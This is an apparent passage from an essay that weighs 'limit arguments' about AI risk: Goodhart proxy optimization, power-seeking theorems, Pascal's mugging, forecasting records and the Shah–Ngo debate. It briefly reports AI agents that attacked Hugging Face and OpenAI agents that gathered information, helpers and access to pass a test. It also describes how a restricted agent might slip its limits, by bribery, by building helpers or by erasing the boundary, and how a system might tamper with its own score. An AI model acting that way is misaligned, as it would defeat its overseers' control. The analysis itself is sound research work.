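To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospitals, where a mistake can be fatal, get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time.

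Calculation is probably the most reliable part of the limit arguments, because other mathematicians can check a proof. Suppose the theory has a 98 percent chance of being adequate, the model has a 30 percent chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 99 percent chance of being correct. The argument then has a 29 percent chance of being sound, and a perfect proof would raise that by less than half a percentage point. Turner considers his own power-seeking theorem correct but practically irrelevant, so his objection is to the model.

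"Adequate" here means good enough for the question at hand, even if some details are false. Von Foerster's curve can't be true in full, because it reaches an infinite human population, but it gave the population of 1990 to within about 6 percent. Likewise, a model's infinite result can be certainly false while a weaker conclusion from the same model, such as a very large but finite loss, remains quite probable. The rule that a model can't be more probable than its conclusion therefore has to be applied to the claim someone wants to defend.

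A second argument for the same conclusion adds support if its flaws are independent of the flaws in the first. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 51 percent. But many arguments about AI risk share the assumption that advanced systems will be close to ideal maximizers. If that assumption has a 30 percent chance of being adequate, the chance that at least one of ten arguments that depend on it is sound is at most 30 percent.

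### Why a bigger claim can count for less

So far the conclusion has been an event that either happens or doesn't. Many limit arguments instead produce a quantity, such as the amount of value at stake, that seems absurdly large. Holden Karnofsky considered this problem for charitable donations in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was replying to donors who pick whichever charity has the highest estimated value per dollar.

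His first example compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. A website that ranks beers handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews, all at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. The imaginary reviews represent a prior, which is what one would believe before seeing the evidence.

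For quantities, GiveWell's post uses bell curves for both the prior and the estimate's error, as in the simplest model of a proxy. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with standard deviation s, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + s²). When s = 10, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1.

Karnofsky applied this to a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. One can be 99.99 percent sure that he is lying and still lose the argument, because 0.0001 × X grows with X, and the stranger can name any X he likes. But suppose the error in such a wild claim is about as large as the claim itself, so that s = X. The adjusted value is then

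$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}$$

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about a millionth for a claim of a million. Naming a bigger number makes the threat weaker.

This result depends on the assumed error and prior. If the error stayed at 10 regardless of the claim's size, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a large enough threat would again justify paying the mugger. In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting toward a prior, but he argued that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is the right prior for the mugger's claim. He also pointed out that the post refutes only maximizing expected value with unadjusted estimates, not maximizing expected value in general.

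In the 1970s, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan worked out what happens more generally when a reading conflicts with a prior. The result for extreme readings depends on whether the measurement error or the prior has the heavier tail. If large errors are more common than large true values, belief returns to the prior as the reading gets more extreme. If large true values are more common, belief follows the reading. In the earlier calculation for proxies, a score of 10 with a heavy-tailed Cauchy error implied a true value of only about 0.2. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the prior has the heavy tail, the estimate becomes 9.8.

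In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs of this behavior for a range of models, but they warn that the proofs are far from covering models as complex as those statisticians use in practice. An argument about superintelligence is even further from the simple models the proofs cover. The result is useful here mainly because it shows that we should ask whether this kind of reasoning goes badly wrong more often than extreme outcomes occur, instead of asking whether the conclusion is too extreme.

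### Where heavy tails come from

Scientists make large measurement errors much more often than their reported uncertainties imply. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compiled 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, it divided the difference by the reported uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve, the result would exceed 5 about 6 times in 10 million. It exceeded 5 in 2 percent of the medical pairs and 12 percent of the laboratory comparisons, and in 6 percent even when national laboratories compared important measurement standards. The differences fitted heavy-tailed distributions, often close to the Cauchy.

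Bailey attributes the extreme disagreements to mistakes and to effects that nobody had thought of. Physicists ran a large collider near Geneva for its first five years without knowing that passing trains affected their measurements. Current from the electric railway was leaking through the ground into the machine's vacuum pipe, where it slightly changed the magnetic field. The physicists found out only because better monitoring showed variations they couldn't explain.

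Errors in arguments about unlimited optimizers should have heavier tails than the physicists' errors. The physicists could check their results with instruments, repeated runs and rival laboratories, while a theorist who derives the behavior of an ideal agent has nothing comparable. The theorist's errors can also be much larger, because omitting one constraint from a model can turn a finite answer into an infinite one, whereas a badly calibrated instrument is usually off by some percentage.

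The world sometimes produces extremes too, so a conclusion can sound absurd and still be true. A kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 million times as much energy when it fissions completely as a kilogram of TNT does when it explodes. A new explosive even a hundred times stronger than TNT would have sounded ridiculous to somebody who knew only chemical ones. Physicists could believe the figure because they had measured the energy of single fissions, and any plausible error in those measurements was far smaller than a factor of a million. They also had no good reason from chemistry to expect that energy to be small.

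When a speculative argument about AI concludes with an enormous number that nothing else supports, the distribution of its errors probably has a heavier tail than the prior. We should then mostly ignore the number and return to the prior, which may already include a serious risk. This doesn't apply to parts of the argument that we can test at ordinary scales, such as whether agents try to learn how a grader works.

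### Forecasts that sounded absurd

Even a vague sense of absurdity could be a useful warning sign. How much it should lower confidence depends on how much more often flawed arguments lead to absurd-sounding conclusions than sound ones do. Suppose that on some subject, 80 percent of flawed arguments have absurd-sounding conclusions, and only 20 percent of sound ones do. If an argument starts with a 50 percent chance of being sound, an absurd-sounding conclusion lowers that chance to 20 percent. If 60 percent of sound arguments had such conclusions, the chance would fall only to 43 percent.

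People's sense of what is absurd has been a poor guide to recent AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecasts were worst in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, when Todd wrote, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

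Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

An earlier tournament fits this pattern, but only for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. Both groups expected far too much of climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general.

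"Almost everyone" also needs some qualification. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, most of whom expected AI to overtake human workers within about 15 years and saw a real danger of catastrophe. The group's median forecasts were close to the actual results on most tests of AI ability, but they underestimated revenue by half and overestimated public concern.

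| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2026, by Todd | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026, by Todd | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, by superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
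| FrontierMath, end of 2025, median in Epoch AI's survey | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025, same survey | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, by superforecasters | 320,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Some bold forecasts failed as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive within the year, and if not then, "next year for sure", but no such AI has arrived. The same collection includes Schmidt's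 prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year or two, so a reader who judged forecasts by how wild they sounded would have been wrong about one of the two men.

### What a good record for trends is worth

Todd gives two main reasons for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a move from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a move from 10 to 20, so a system that looks hopeless may be only a few doublings from solving most of the test. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

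The history of AI hype can lead people to correct their forecasts in the wrong direction. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI researchers had repeatedly overhyped their field, and asked whether people should adjust present forecasts for that pattern. Forecasts made in early 2025 were usually too low already, so a large discount for past hype would have made them less accurate.

When a forecast extends a measured trend by a year or two, the fact that it sounds absurd is poor evidence against it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat an algorithm that continued the current trend, although this was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

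None of this vindicates arguments about infinite optimizers. Scores on FrontierMath can't exceed 100 percent, and predicting that they would rise didn't require a theory of unlimited agents. A researcher who thinks the theorems on power-seeking are worthless could have made the same forecast as one who believes them, so the forecast's success isn't evidence for either view. The part of *AI 2027* that most resembles a limit argument is the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and the predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded all concern the time before it. Von Foerster's population curve also did well for decades before the date at which it went to infinity.

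The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who did better on the 38 questions with known answers gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the risk of human extinction than those who did worse. The many misses on AI are also closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen, because a forecaster who underestimated the trend after 2024 got mathematics, programming and revenue wrong together. Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and according to Todd they were right.

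### Can "AI is different" answer everything?

Precedent is the usual check on a conclusion that sounds absurd, but *But AI is Different* argues that people worried about AI can escape any precedent by imagining an AI extreme enough that it no longer applies. Societies controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, but the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable than any rebel and less like us. Humans and chimpanzees aren't strict optimizers, but the reply is that something intelligent enough would find ways to optimize that we can't foresee. Computing power limits how fast today's systems can improve, but the reply is that a cleverer system would get around that limit. *But AI is Different* calls this reasoning self-sealing, because no present observation can count against a future system that nobody has specified. It gives the premise of such a system as the reason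 well-informed people can look at the same evidence and put the risk at 1 percent or at 50.

The complaint is fair when the only difference offered is "more intelligent", with no account of how intelligence removes the particular obstacle. People who reply this way also tend to overlook that each time they imagine a more powerful system to get around a precedent, they raise P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the system exists, but lower P(A), the probability that it will exist.

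An AI agent that comments under the name Luci replied that if nobody can predict an unprecedented system by abstract argument, nobody can confidently compare it to slave societies or past technology panics either, since choosing a precedent is also a judgment about what matters. Another commenter accepted that the history of technology is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but not to whether AI will automate all mental work. Electricity and television didn't, but there was never a clear way they could have. The essay also claims that such philosophical arguments have a poor forecasting record. That may be true, but the researchers who wrongly expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem weren't relying on a philosophical argument.

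Luci then argued that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when there is so much to lose. That is advice about what to do, and it works only if the probability of that loss is more than negligible, since otherwise it is the same as the mugger's argument.

Estimates of that probability based on precedents vary widely. Freitas-Groff (2023) compared several reference classes, such as the effects of human intelligence on other species and the effects of corporations, and got anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. He concluded that the risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, though most of the classes don't make extinction more likely than not. Suppose we use the two ends of his range as the chance of extinction if the limit argument is flawed, and keep 90 percent as the chance if it is sound. Someone who thinks the argument has a 30 percent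 chance of being sound gets an overall risk of 27 percent using the low end and 39 percent using the high end. Someone who gives it only a 1 percent chance gets 0.9 percent or 17 percent. The choice of precedent therefore matters more to people who trust the limit argument less.

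## Which tests separate a prediction from an artefact?

Physicists, decision theorists and critics of AI risk have used several specific tests to judge how likely a limit argument is to be sound. Each test exposes a different kind of mistake, and the same conclusion can pass one and fail another.

### Do finite cases approach the extreme result?

Norton's distinction between limit properties and limit systems suggests the simplest test, which is to calculate the result for larger and larger finite cases and see whether it approaches the result for the infinite case. If it doesn't, the infinite result is no guide to how finite systems behave. Longer and longer capsules approach the infinite cylinder, but no finite row of springs starts moving by itself, as an infinite row can.

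This test examines only the model. Von Foerster's population curve passes because it rises smoothly toward infinity, but the real population diverged from it. A result can also approach its limit so slowly that no real case ever gets near the limit.

### Does the order of the limits matter?

In many arguments about AI, designers reduce the errors in a proxy towards zero while the optimizer gets stronger without bound. The outcome can depend on which limit we take first.

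Suppose that nearly all states of the world are worth 0.9 to people and also score 0.9 on the proxy. A small fraction ε of them are worthless to people but score 1. Under the exponential rule from the railway example, where k is the optimization pressure, the probability of ending up in a worthless state is

$$P=\frac{\varepsilon\,e^{0.1k}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,e^{0.1k}}$$

P approaches 1 as k goes to infinity with ε fixed above zero, but it approaches 0 as ε shrinks to zero with k fixed. The effect of almost unlimited optimization on an almost perfect proxy therefore depends on the values of ε and k. If one state in a million is misjudged, P reaches one half at k = 138. If one in a trillion is misjudged, P reaches one half at k = 276, so making errors a million times rarer only doubles the optimization pressure needed.

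*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proves more generally that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it disagrees with people by more than a small amount in only a small share of states. This is true however small the amount and the share are. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the proxy at the state that people value least.

The order stops mattering if the proxy is close to the true value in every state. If the two never differ by more than 0.01, even an unlimited search for the highest proxy score ends in a state worth at most 0.02 less than the best one. But the researchers doubt that anybody could guarantee such closeness, because a change in a tiny set of states is enough to break it.

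Grace is more hopeful about the errors that remain after training. She points out that AI-generated faces almost never lack a nose, which a child drawing a face from memory might forget. This is good evidence about typical outputs, but weaker evidence about an optimizer that searches for the image a face detector scores highest, since that image may not look like a face.

When the order matters, the argument isn't refuted. The outcome depends on which quantity changes faster, and neither limit contains that information.

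### Does the conclusion survive when the constraint returns?

Under Earman's principle, an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* applies a similar test to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about arbitrarily large losses. The theorem applies only if the true utility function has no lowest possible value. Neth finds this restriction implausible, because optimizing a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

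One of his examples has two good things, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> at or below 20. The true utility is x + y, but the proxy is happiness alone, so an optimizer ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If x and y both started at 3, the true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. It rises slightly if both started at 2, because beauty could fall by only 2 before reaching zero.

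Neth replaces the theorem's condition with one he calls Actual Balance. This condition holds when something the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Then optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now, even if utility has a lower limit. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of publications may at first gain from the extra work. But if no number of papers can make up for the loss of all significance, the department will eventually be worse off than when it started.

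Actual Balance uses only the ranking of states from better to worse, so it can't distinguish a slight loss from a terrible one. Neth also considers a version of the example that compresses utility into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>). The harm remains, but the fall from 6 to 4.25 becomes a fall from 0.998 to 0.986.

Restoring constraints is harder in models of AI than in models of stars or ovens. Electrons in a star can't move faster than light, but an AI agent may get around a rule, a budget or a locked door. A critic who adds such a restriction to the model also has to explain why the agent would leave it in place.

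### Can the critic name the constraint and show that it binds?

The objection that there must be some limit is incomplete until the critic says what the limit is and shows that it takes effect before the result people are worried about. The casino's wealth is such a limit in the St. Petersburg game. The number of possible texts is also finite, but that doesn't answer the worry about reward models, because no developer will ever sample enough answers to reach that limit.

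Grace lists several limits on what greater intelligence can achieve. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, better designers can't make forks much more useful, and chaos prevents long-range weather forecasts. She still guesses that many tasks leave a lot of room to perform above human level. The tasks relevant to a takeover include persuasion, hacking and strategy, and none of her examples shows how far above human level performance on those tasks could go.

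She also argues that human power comes mainly from society rather than individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to build better weapons by itself. This argument is convincing for a single machine, but much weaker for thousands of copies that share their work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

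An argument can pass this test simply because nobody understands its subject. In June 1900, for example, no physicist could have named the constraint that keeps the energy in an oven finite.

### How much optimization does it take?

A claim that enough optimization leads to disaster can be true even if nothing will ever optimize that much. It helps to ask separately where more optimization starts to do harm, where people would have been better off with none, and where the result is catastrophic. The curve for picking the best of many chatbot answers has the first two thresholds, at its peak and where it falls back to zero. It has no threshold for catastrophe because it measures only the quality of answers.

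It also matters whether one amount of optimization is dangerous for every flawed proxy or each proxy has its own threshold. In the example with rare misjudged states, the threshold is about 10 × ln(1/ε). It is finite for every ε above zero but grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no single amount of optimization k is dangerous for every flawed proxy.

Grace tests the argument that AI would seek power against her own wish for a good romance. Taking over the universe would probably help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that it isn't worth considering. The same is true of almost any human goal. Taking over is presumably easier for an advanced AI, but the argument holds only if it is so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one available.

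A prediction also requires an estimate of how large the error in the goal is. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity. To do that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else enough to outweigh the harm.

Marklund and colleagues quantify part of this by measuring in bits how much information about human preferences a safe proxy needs. A proxy built from a message of a fixed number of bits can't contain more information than the message. Their theorem includes no comparable measure of the agent's ability.

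Defenders can reply that a missing number doesn't make a claim false. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* uses "unbounded" to mean that the amount of optimization is unknown, not infinite. It accepts that this model must be wrong in some way, but calls it "a productive mistake" because it shows what people can conclude without knowing the details. This is a reasonable way to study a problem, but anyone who wants to regulate optimization has to know whether the unknown threshold is close or very far away. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) raises this difficulty because its subtitle calls for a "principled limit" on general-purpose AI optimization, and that limit has to be set somewhere.

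### Does the argument condemn familiar things that turned out otherwise?

Grace restates the basic case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they will take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so the original argument must be missing something.

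She anticipates the reply that corporations differ because they consist of people, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals coherently. She says the argument must then mention these properties, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, compares companies with superintelligent AI. If a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played much better than its strongest player. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because many people can work on the design in parallel. But a company can't think faster than its staff or redesign their brains. Its directors and employees won't accept their own deaths to raise profits. It also has to deal with rivals, governments and customers who are about as intelligent as its own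 people.

An AI system could escape all of these limits. Arbital lists faster thinking, copies that cooperate perfectly, improvements to the system's own algorithms, and a willingness to kill everyone who stands in its way. Real systems already work faster than people on many tasks and do a growing share of AI research. Perfect cooperation and the willingness to kill are still assumptions.

The reply answers Grace, but it also narrows the argument. The danger now comes from systems that can outpace and outmaneuver everyone else and have goals that lead them to do so, rather than from any capable system with imperfect goals. That claim needs its own evidence.

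Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that governments are a better comparison than companies. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organizations should pose the largest risks. This comparison is less comforting than Grace's, because governments have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. But it still doesn't show that powerful organizations usually try to take total control.

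In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges describes another argument that would prove too much. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that almost none of them work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one that does. They wrongly treat evolution as a random draw, when it moves in small steps between similar proteins, such as those for seeing red and green, which are about 96 percent alike. The same reasoning would show that a phone's autocorrect can't work, because there are too many possible texts to check.

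Gyges thinks people make this mistake when they argue that AI will kill everyone because most possible minds would. Developers start from existing systems and train them on data that people produced, rather than drawing minds at random. This supports the earlier objections to counting goals, but it doesn't make training safe, as the CoinRun agent showed.

How much this test proves depends on the comparison, and each side can pick a different one. A critic can point to corporations, while a defender can point to what humans did to less intelligent species.

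### Can the model represent what the argument turns on?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. In its weak version, almost any goal people specify would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization this takes and how the amount depends on the goal. The weak version doesn't imply that AI will cause extinction, because that much optimization may be out of reach. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask what sort of model could help people find out.

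They use a rocket to explain the problem. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. A model can test Bob's argument only if it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it, but this is no evidence against Bob. Even a model with a moving Moon is not enough if it leaves out the Moon's diameter. But a model can still test the argument if it is wrong about many things that don't affect it.

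Kovarik and colleagues examine a four-step argument that a powerful agent will cause human extinction. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because it is hard to define things like happiness, or even a human being, in terms of basic physics. Second, an agent with an imperfect goal will have reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, people need those surroundings to live, so enough disruption will kill them. Fourth, restrictions on the agent's actions will fail if it is powerful enough.

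The last step is the most complicated. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could bribe somebody to act for it, build a helper that the order doesn't cover, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

From these steps they derive conditions for a useful model:

- The things that people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If the agent just chooses between two actions labeled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of defining harm.
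- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way around restrictions. There must be other agents or powerful processes that it can use, or it must be able to copy itself, or the restrictions must be part of the environment, or the environment must be able to surprise the designer.
- Whoever built or chose the model must have been trying to represent the real problem. The rules of chess are an accurate model of chess but not of a war between medieval kingdoms.

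To prove anything about such a model, experts must also find nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal. They can do this for some kinds of poker. The real world meets every other condition but not this one. Each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues worry that no model simple enough to solve will meet them all. Experiments may not help, because people shouldn't test an extinction hypothesis directly, and even indirect tests may require increasingly powerful AI. The risk could therefore be real even if current scientific methods can't detect it.

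If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a rigorous proof of catastrophe is little reassurance. By the same reasoning, a theorem that predicts catastrophe is weak evidence for it. The railway model, for example, takes the value of a collision as given, and the two-room model of power-seeking contains no people. However, Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that a suitable model is impossible, and if every solvable model fails their test, the test can't separate good arguments from bad ones.

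It may help to divide the question into smaller parts. Anyone can check Bob's claim about the rocket's speed without knowing the Moon's diameter. Similarly, Gao and colleagues didn't need to represent extinction to test whether stronger optimization makes a reward model less reliable.

### The three arguments compared

Each of the three main arguments combines claims that do very differently on these tests, so the table lists each claim separately. "Pass" means the test supports reading the claim as a prediction, and "fail" means it counts against that reading. "Open" means the result depends on facts that nobody has established or that vary from case to case.

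| Claim | Finite cases approach it | Order of limits | Constraint restored | Named constraint | Amount needed | Familiar cases | Model represents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: infinite stakes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Open | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Utility: reckless finite gambles | Pass | Not applicable | Open | Open | Open | Open | Pass |
| Goodhart: unlimited loss | Pass | Open | Fail | Fail | Fail | Open | Fail |
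| Goodhart: worse than before | Pass | Open | Pass | Open | Open | Pass | Pass |
| Convergence: useful means | Pass | Pass | Pass | Open | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Convergence: total control | Pass | Open | Open | Open | Fail | Open | Fail |

**Infinite stakes.** The shortened St. Petersburg games grow in value as they get longer, but the proof that a lottery is better than itself needs infinitely many prizes. The order of limits also matters, because in the doubling bet the average keeps growing even though eventual ruin is certain. Capping utility removes the infinity, but while a critic can name a binding limit on money, nobody can be certain that value itself has one. The infinite result comes from the list of prizes, so no finite amount of optimization produces it. The argument also undermines ordinary decisions, since it gives no reason to fasten a seat belt if every option carries a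 tiny chance of an infinite prize. However, the model does contain everything the argument depends on, namely probabilities and utilities.

**Reckless finite gambles.** The argument that an agent would repeatedly risk everything to double its stake involves only finite quantities, so there is no limit to compare with the finite cases and no order of limits to check. A cap stops the agent from gambling only if it is already close to the cap, which depends on the design. The model represents the choice well and specifies the odds and prizes exactly, but it doesn't specify how closely a real system must resemble a maximizer before it would accept the gamble. The fact that most firms don't repeatedly bet everything is weak evidence, because any that did would soon have disappeared.

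**Unlimited loss.** In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, the true goal falls steadily as the proxy score rises, so finite cases do approach the extreme result. Whether the loss appears depends on how fast the proxy's errors shrink compared with the growth in pressure. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the loss is finite. The loss also grows so slowly that even extremely high scores bring only a modest one, which counts against the claim. Schools and companies have never pushed a proxy nearly that hard, so familiar cases can't settle whether the claim is right. Models that predict unlimited loss either assume that things can get worse without end or, like the curve for chatbot answers, extend a formula beyond the range where it can hold.

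The tests conflict here. The lower limit should count for more than the smooth approach because it is likely a fact about the world, while the smooth approach shows only that the model is consistent with its own limit.

The claim that the outcome is **worse than before** depends on the order of limits in the same way, but finite experiments on reward models show the decline, and both Neth and Marklund and colleagues derive harm with bounded utility. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep the grid they have, and random changes would probably cause only small problems. A very capable agent with the wrong objective could destroy the value people get from the grid.

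The most promising constraint is that people can stop optimizing. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things get worse and then switching the system off. But people may notice the harm late or blame it on something else, and the system may resist. Gao and colleagues measured how much optimization it takes for things to get worse with small reward models, but Neth's results apply only in the long run and give no rate. Teaching to the test and counting publications have both done harm, which supports the claim that optimizing a proxy eventually makes things worse. The models behind this claim represent that sort of loss adequately, but they would fail the last test if the claim were that everyone would die.

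**Useful means.** Agents at OpenAI sought information, helpers and access in order to pass a test, so this behavior doesn't require a limit and can occur under real-world constraints. The claim that many goals favor such means doesn't depend on the order of limits. A claim about all goals would, because no single level of patience is enough for every goal. Critics can point to time as a constraint, since an agent that only wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't stop to gather resources, but this constraint applies only to some tasks. The July incident also shows that present abilities can be enough, and people and companies seek money for many different purposes. The theorems fail the last test because they don't represent which goals training produces, so the observed behavior is better evidence than the mathematics.

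**Total control.** *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a continuity argument to show that nearly absolute power is almost as valuable to an agent as absolute power. The value of power therefore approaches its limit smoothly, but the argument doesn't address the difficulty or risk of gaining that power. The order in which an agent's abilities improve matters because it may become better at its ordinary work before it becomes better at seizing power. The more it can expect to achieve through ordinary work, the less reason it has to risk trying to seize power.

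Costs, rivals and laws make a takeover a bad plan for nearly every human goal. They might do the same for AI systems, unless those systems can easily remove these obstacles, and nobody knows how easily they could. The argument leaves open how much ability would be enough. Corporations are evidence against it, but Arbital gives reasons why AI might be different. The models leave out the people the agent would have to defeat and how it would do so.

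The argument for infinite stakes fails because of a contradiction, which is a reason to reject its model. The argument for total control fails because it lacks a threshold and its model leaves out people. These two failures leave its conclusion unsupported but don't show that it is false, so the tests don't establish total control as either a prediction or an artefact.

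## Is a limit argument useful if no system ever reaches the limit?

An argument with no threshold can't predict when a disaster will happen, but it may still help people decide what not to build. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo debated this in 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments under James Fodor's *Critical review of the precipice* (2020). Fodor had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 2,000. Shah put it at about 8 percent, and Ngo also took the danger seriously. Shah and Ngo disagreed about whether imagining a perfect optimizer helps to explain the danger.

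### Bombs and black holes

Shah preferred an argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Much AI research consists of writing down an objective and building machines that optimize it better. Shah thought a perfect optimizer pursuing such an objective in the real world would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. He therefore wanted a better argument for safety than that present optimizers are imperfect, especially since future ones will be stronger.

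Ngo agreed that perfect optimizers are pathological, but said nobody will train anything "within light-years of perfect optimisation". He compared Shah's argument to refusing to build bigger bombs because a large enough bomb would form a black hole and destroy the Earth, which may be true but has very little to do with why bombs are dangerous.

Shah accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. If he knew that bombs above some size would form a black hole, but didn't know that size, he would see this as a good reason to stop building bigger ones and to work out how to make bombs that don't destroy the Earth.

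The physics of real bombs partly supports each of them. A ball of TNT at its normal density becomes a black hole only when it weighs about as much as 100 million suns, and less than a trillionth of that amount contains enough energy to blow the Earth apart. Ngo is right that the black hole is the wrong mechanism. But anyone who used the black hole threshold as the maximum safe size would permit bombs that could destroy the planet just by exploding, so the limit argument underestimates the danger here.

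Shah's reply also depends on how uncertain the threshold is. Suppose bombs keep doubling in size, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 doublings. The next doubling then has a 5 percent chance of destroying the Earth. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 20,000 doublings, it is still unknown, but the chance is 1 in 20,000. In the first case, the chance rises to 20 percent after 15 safe doublings, so a good safety record isn't enough to show that the next doubling is safe.

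### From perfect to better than human

Shah then said that he would make the same claims about optimization "significantly" better than a human's. That position is much stronger because such systems can exist.

Ngo replied that they already did. The standard training algorithm can produce a neural network that performs a task well, though no person could write one out by hand. He asked what would happen if developers made this algorithm many times better and used it to train an image classifier on CIFAR, a collection of small labeled pictures. The classifier would memorize the pictures long before it learned anything about the computer that scores it. Tampering with the score might take a few dozen correct steps, and nothing in the pictures would guide the classifier toward those steps. If there are 30 steps, each with ten options and only one right choice, a blind search needs about 10<sup>30</sup>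 attempts, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion attempts per second.

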